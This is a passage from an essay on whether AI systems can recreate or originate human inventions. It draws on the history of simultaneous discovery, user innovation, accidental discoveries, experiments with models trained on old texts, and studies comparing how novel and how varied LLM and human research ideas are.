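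Recreating an idea is easier than having it first. A patent examiner who ran a machine 1,000 times could compare each output with the application and spot the match. A company looking for an invention would have nothing to compare the outputs with, and might discard the good one. A machine might therefore be able to recreate an insight that, in practice, only a person would have acted on.

### Inventions that several people made

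The history of discovery is good reason to doubt that most insights need a particular person. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The sociologist Robert Merton later studied 264 such cases with Elinor Barber. Of these, 179 involved two people, 51 involved three, and two involved nine. Even the greatest scientists often made discoveries that someone else also made. Merton and Barber found that Lord Kelvin had reported at least 32 such occasions.

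The legal scholar Mark Lemley applied this to patents in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012). He concluded that two or more teams had independently invented almost every significant new technology at nearly the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, filed papers on the telephone on the same day in 1876. *Same question, different history* (2026) lists 21 inventions and discoveries with rival claimants, including the light bulb, calculus, insulin and the jet engine. Some of the rivals, such as those for movable type, worked centuries apart.

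Simultaneous invention doesn't mean someone else would soon have found every idea. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared discoveries to 1,000 apples on a tree, with 1,000 blindfolded people each picking one at random, so that several people could pick the same apple. On average, 184 apples have two pickers and 61 have three, which is close to Merton's counts. Another 368 apples have only one picker, and 368 have none. Those last two numbers can't be checked against Merton's list, because it leaves out discoveries that only one person made and those that everyone missed. If Price's model is roughly right, many discoveries had a single discoverer by chance and were no harder to make than the rest.

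These duplicate inventions suggest that much of what the inventors needed was already public, and a machine can read public information. But the inventors were all human, so the record does not prove that a machine could have made the same inventions.

### Noticing a problem

Ouellette objects on Written Description that the hard part of inventing is often finding the problem. This objection also applies to Abbott's forecast, because a machine that solves every problem it is given may never be given the one that matters.

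*Will AI Replace Inventors?*, an essay by an inventor with 204 US patents, gives the example of a robot that enters a hotel room at 87°F (31°C), finds the temperature within its operating limits, and does nothing. A human guest is hot and realises the hotel has turned off the cooling to save money. An inventor might think of starting the air conditioner shortly before each guest arrives, using the check-in time or the location of the guest's phone.

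The inventor's advantage here is mostly access to information. Engineers have long known which temperatures people find comfortable, so a system connected to the thermostat and the booking records could detect the problem without feeling hot. The essay's objections are that a guest may comment only that the room was too warm, without mentioning that it was too warm on arrival, and that privacy rules may prevent the hotel from matching comments to rooms. Both are obstacles to collecting data, and a hotel could remove them if it wanted to.

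Unspoken needs are harder to find because people stop complaining about a nuisance once they accept it as normal, so the complaint never reaches any database. Sensors might still record what people do about it, such as propping a door open or taping over a light, but someone has to suspect that the behaviour matters. Abbott would reply that AGI could do this too, since he defines it as able to set goals and solve unknown problems. But we can't infer from a definition how soon a real system will manage it.

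People still usually find the problem. Anthropic (2026) describes a physics result that OpenAI published in February, in which people identified the problem and a model found a simple formula behind a complicated expression. The main result, that a certain quantity in particle physics is not zero, would have been interesting without the formula. People may choose the problems partly out of habit, since researchers seldom ask a model to do it.

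### The experience of users

People who use a product often know things about it that its maker does not. In 1976 Eric von Hippel, an economist at MIT, published a study of 111 improvements to scientific instruments such as electron microscopes. Users had invented, built and first tested about 80 per cent of those they considered significant. In a later survey, von Hippel, Jeroen de Jong and Stephen Flowers found that 6.1 per cent of UK adults had created or modified a consumer product for their own use in the previous three years.

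Von Hippel explained this partly by "sticky" information, meaning knowledge that is hard to transfer. A surgeon who knows exactly when an instrument slips can often learn a little engineering more easily than the manufacturer can learn what surgery is like. Users also have a stronger motive, because they benefit from the first working version even if nobody sells it.

Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, was afraid of sleeping through the alarm on her glucose monitor. In 2013 she and Scott Leibrand found a way to get her readings off the device and make a louder alarm. They later connected the monitor to her insulin pump so that a small computer could adjust the dose. Medical companies were already working on automatic insulin delivery, but Lewis had a lead because she needed the device every night and was willing to test it on herself.

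Neither of those advantages requires unusual intelligence, and AI affects them in two ways. Someone like Lewis can now describe the trouble to a chatbot and get help with the electronics and code, which should let more users invent. But the description also moves the sticky information into a machine. If thousands of patients report the same problem, the system's developer may see a need that each patient thought was theirs alone. That would still depend on someone having the problem and mentioning it.

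Companies can buy some private experience in the form of hospital records, factory logs or recordings of people at work, and whoever owns that data has the advantage. The unwritten know-how that makes a process work is harder to buy, and people can't sell knowledge of a problem they haven't noticed.

### Accidents

Lemley found that the few inventions with a single inventor often came from an accident or an experimental error. This makes sense because an accident does not depend on what the field already knows, so nobody else is about to have the same one.

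In 1938 Roy Plunkett, a chemist at DuPont, opened the valve on a cylinder of refrigerant gas and nothing came out, though the cylinder weighed as much as a full one. He and his assistant had it sawn open and found a slippery white powder, later sold as Teflon. Software could have detected the same mismatch using readings from a pressure gauge and a scale. It was harder to decide to cut the cylinder open instead of replacing it.

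As long as people do the bench work, they will make some of the accidental discoveries, even if a machine planned every experiment. Robotic laboratories would take over this source of discoveries too, and could have more accidents because they run more experiments. They might also have fewer useful ones, since their designers try to prevent contamination and irregular procedures. The biologist Max Delbrück recommended "limited sloppiness" for this reason, meaning enough for something unexpected to happen but not so much that nobody can work out what it was.

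A machine may also fail to recognise when something unexpected happens. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on a feature in *Nature*, describes an experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues. They gave a model data from several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity, and it produced a different wrong law for each. A learner that makes a new rule for every case never finds an exception that would prompt it to look for a deeper explanation. But that model specialised in orbits, and a general system that reasons in words might handle the contradiction better.

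### A break with what the field assumes

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in new ways. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an accepted set of rules, as when a chemist tries variations on a known class of compounds. Transformational creativity changes the rules, which allows ideas that were impossible before. Only transformational creativity gives a clear reason to think that the advantage lies in the mind, because the other two kinds depend mainly on knowledge and patient search.

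Language models seem to be best at combining existing ideas. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, took 11,683 recent papers in machine learning and the natural sciences and identified four to eight earlier papers that probably led to each one. They gave nine models summaries of the earlier papers and asked for a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then classified every human and machine idea by why it was worth pursuing and how it would be carried out.

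Only 12.1 per cent of the human ideas started from noticing that two bodies of work should be connected, compared with 47.1 to 64.2 per cent of the AI ideas, depending on the model. Replacing one part of an existing method with something else was the main move in 9.1 per cent of human ideas, but only 0.9 per cent of those from the two models that Chen and colleagues examined most closely.

They measured variety with normalised entropy. If a share *p*ᵢ of the ideas falls into category *i*, out of seven categories, the score is

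*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + … + *p*₇ log₂ *p*₇) / log₂ 7.

The score is 1 when the ideas are spread evenly across categories and 0 when they all fall into one. For the reasons behind the ideas, people scored 0.93 and the models between 0.55 and 0.76. Turning on reasoning made the models' ideas more concentrated, raising the share of connecting ideas from 50 to 71 per cent for one model and from 52 to 59 per cent for another.

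The comparison somewhat favors the human ideas, because they had survived peer review, while each model gave one answer to one request. Asking a model what several papers leave out also encourages it to connect them, although Chen and colleagues got similar results with other wordings. And connecting two fields can produce an excellent invention. Still, *IDEAFix* (2026), which tested ways of getting models to abandon familiar solutions, reached a similar conclusion, that models recombine existing knowledge very well but appear less able to produce transformative ideas.

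In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models have a built-in weakness at abduction, which means proposing an explanation that nobody had considered, often from very few observations. He distinguishes this from deduction, which applies a known rule to a case, and induction, which derives a rule from many cases. He argues that Einstein could not have found the axioms of general relativity by induction, because he had little experimental evidence when he developed the theory, or by deduction, because axioms are starting points. Zahavy accepts that a language model could work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but says it could not have made the "jump" to them.

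This year's results in mathematics address only part of his argument. AI has overturned beliefs that most experts held, such as the supposed limit on how fast a computer can multiply, but it did so by deduction from accepted axioms. In May 2026 AI also refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. 张 reports that Mullainathan called this a genuine conceptual advance because the system introduced small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force. But the system was also combining ideas already in the literature. Inventing a new framework may differ only in degree from inventing a small abstraction, in which case it is too strong to say that AI "can't" do it.

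Zahavy thinks a model needs something like sensory experience, which a realistic simulation of the physical world might supply. This suggests that people's advantage, even in unusual insight, could come partly from their access to such experience.

### Models that know only the past

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed testing whether a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A modern model can't take this test because its training data includes the theory. Telling it to pretend not to know the theory does not reliably remove that knowledge, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026).

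Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it observations that the physics of the time could not explain. For the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, it once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. Most of its other answers failed, and it often imitated the language of old physics books without following the argument. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla's description of one version, explains that he used reinforcement learning to train it to reason about contradictions between experiments and nineteenth-century physics. For general relativity, he also supplied Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. Because Hla chose the contradictions himself, even a success would have left open whether the model could find the problem.

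A larger model called talkie has 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and learned from English text published before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) proposed testing such models on later inventions, including Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent on xerography, the process used in photocopiers, but they had no results for those when they released the model in April. When they showed it example programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, it wrote a few correct ones of its own, all very simple. In the best case, it was given a program that encoded a cipher and wrote the one that decoded it, which required changing one plus sign to a minus.

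Leaks are hard to prevent, since a scanned book may have the wrong date or a modern introduction. Talkie had information about the United Nations, which was founded in 1945. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check for leaks in which researchers ask a model about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 and look for correct answers about events after its cutoff. If a description of an invention leaked in the same way, a model that recalled it would seem to have had an insight.

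Failure is also hard to interpret because these models are weak. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, talkie's conversational version scored 23 per cent on knowledge questions, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98 per cent. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect enough old text to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is years behind the best current systems. There may not be enough writing from before 1911 to train a model comparable to those systems.

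*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter version, where a committee of experts secretly picks a past breakthrough and assembles everything people knew before it. So far, the experiments with old texts show that small models, like most physicists, do not make great discoveries.

### Whether AI's ideas survive testing

The best-known comparison of human and AI ideas, the 2024 Stanford study, initially favoured the AI. Experts in language processing, who did not know the source of each idea, rated the AI's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and those of human researchers 4.84. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that each person contributed one idea, while the AI generated many and kept the best. That is reasonable for Abbott's purposes, since a company would do the same.

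In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers carry out ideas from that study. Each received a human or AI idea at random and spent about 100 hours on it. Other experts reviewed the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
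|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on all four measures. The AI's ideas finished slightly behind, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. The ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The comparison is still a useful warning about method, because an idea that looks original on paper may look that way because nobody has tried it.

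Newer studies have mostly gone back to judging ideas on paper, with less favourable results for AI. *IdeaTaste* (2026), from November, compared groups of AI agents with communities of human researchers. It measured how often the agents arrived at ideas that people really had, which is close to Abbott's criterion. On average the agents reached only 18 per cent of the human level, and no group reached half of it, even though some of the models may have been trained on the human papers. No group matched the variety of human ideas either, although some cited a wider range of earlier work than people did.

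In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), an expert compared 30 AI ideas with 30 human ones known to be novel and judged none of the AI's ideas novel. That was one person's opinion, and the AI had written its ideas from a simple prompt. But 25 of the 30 pairs were ones an AI judge had gotten wrong. *HindSight* (2026) found that the more novel an AI judge considered an idea, the less likely the idea was to match a later published paper. This doesn't prove the judge wrong, since a truly original idea might not match anything for years, but it does make it risky to let AI choose the one insight worth keeping from 1,000 runs.

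### When everyone asks the same machine

An ordinary person's best chance of inventing something may be to think differently from the AI that everyone else is using. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that if many researchers rely on the same models, their ideas may be individually as good as before but less varied as a group. Scoring each idea separately can't detect that loss of variety.

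There is evidence of such narrowing in science. Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans analysed 41.3 million papers for a January 2026 study in *Nature*. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.6 per cent fall in the range of topics scientists studied. Most of the papers predate chatbots, so machine learning probably caused the fall by drawing researchers to questions with plenty of data. Productive scientists may also have adopted AI sooner, which would exaggerate its effect on output.

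Studies disagree about how similar the models' ideas are. One asked 25 models for metaphors about time, 50 times each, and found that the answers fell into two main groups. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 models and 12 topics, and found more than two groups for every topic. It also points out that the earlier study didn't measure how similar people's answers would be. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) compared metaphors from people and from simulated people, and found less variety among the simulated people than in any of the human groups. Raising the randomness of the models' output increased the variety but made the language less fluent.

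Developers could make AI models more varied by training them on different data or rewarding unusual answers. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) presents a method that looks for coherent research directions that people are unlikely to think of. If methods like this work, machines will produce unusual insights that people cannot easily recreate, and an ordinary inventor will no longer stand out just by thinking differently from a standard AI model.
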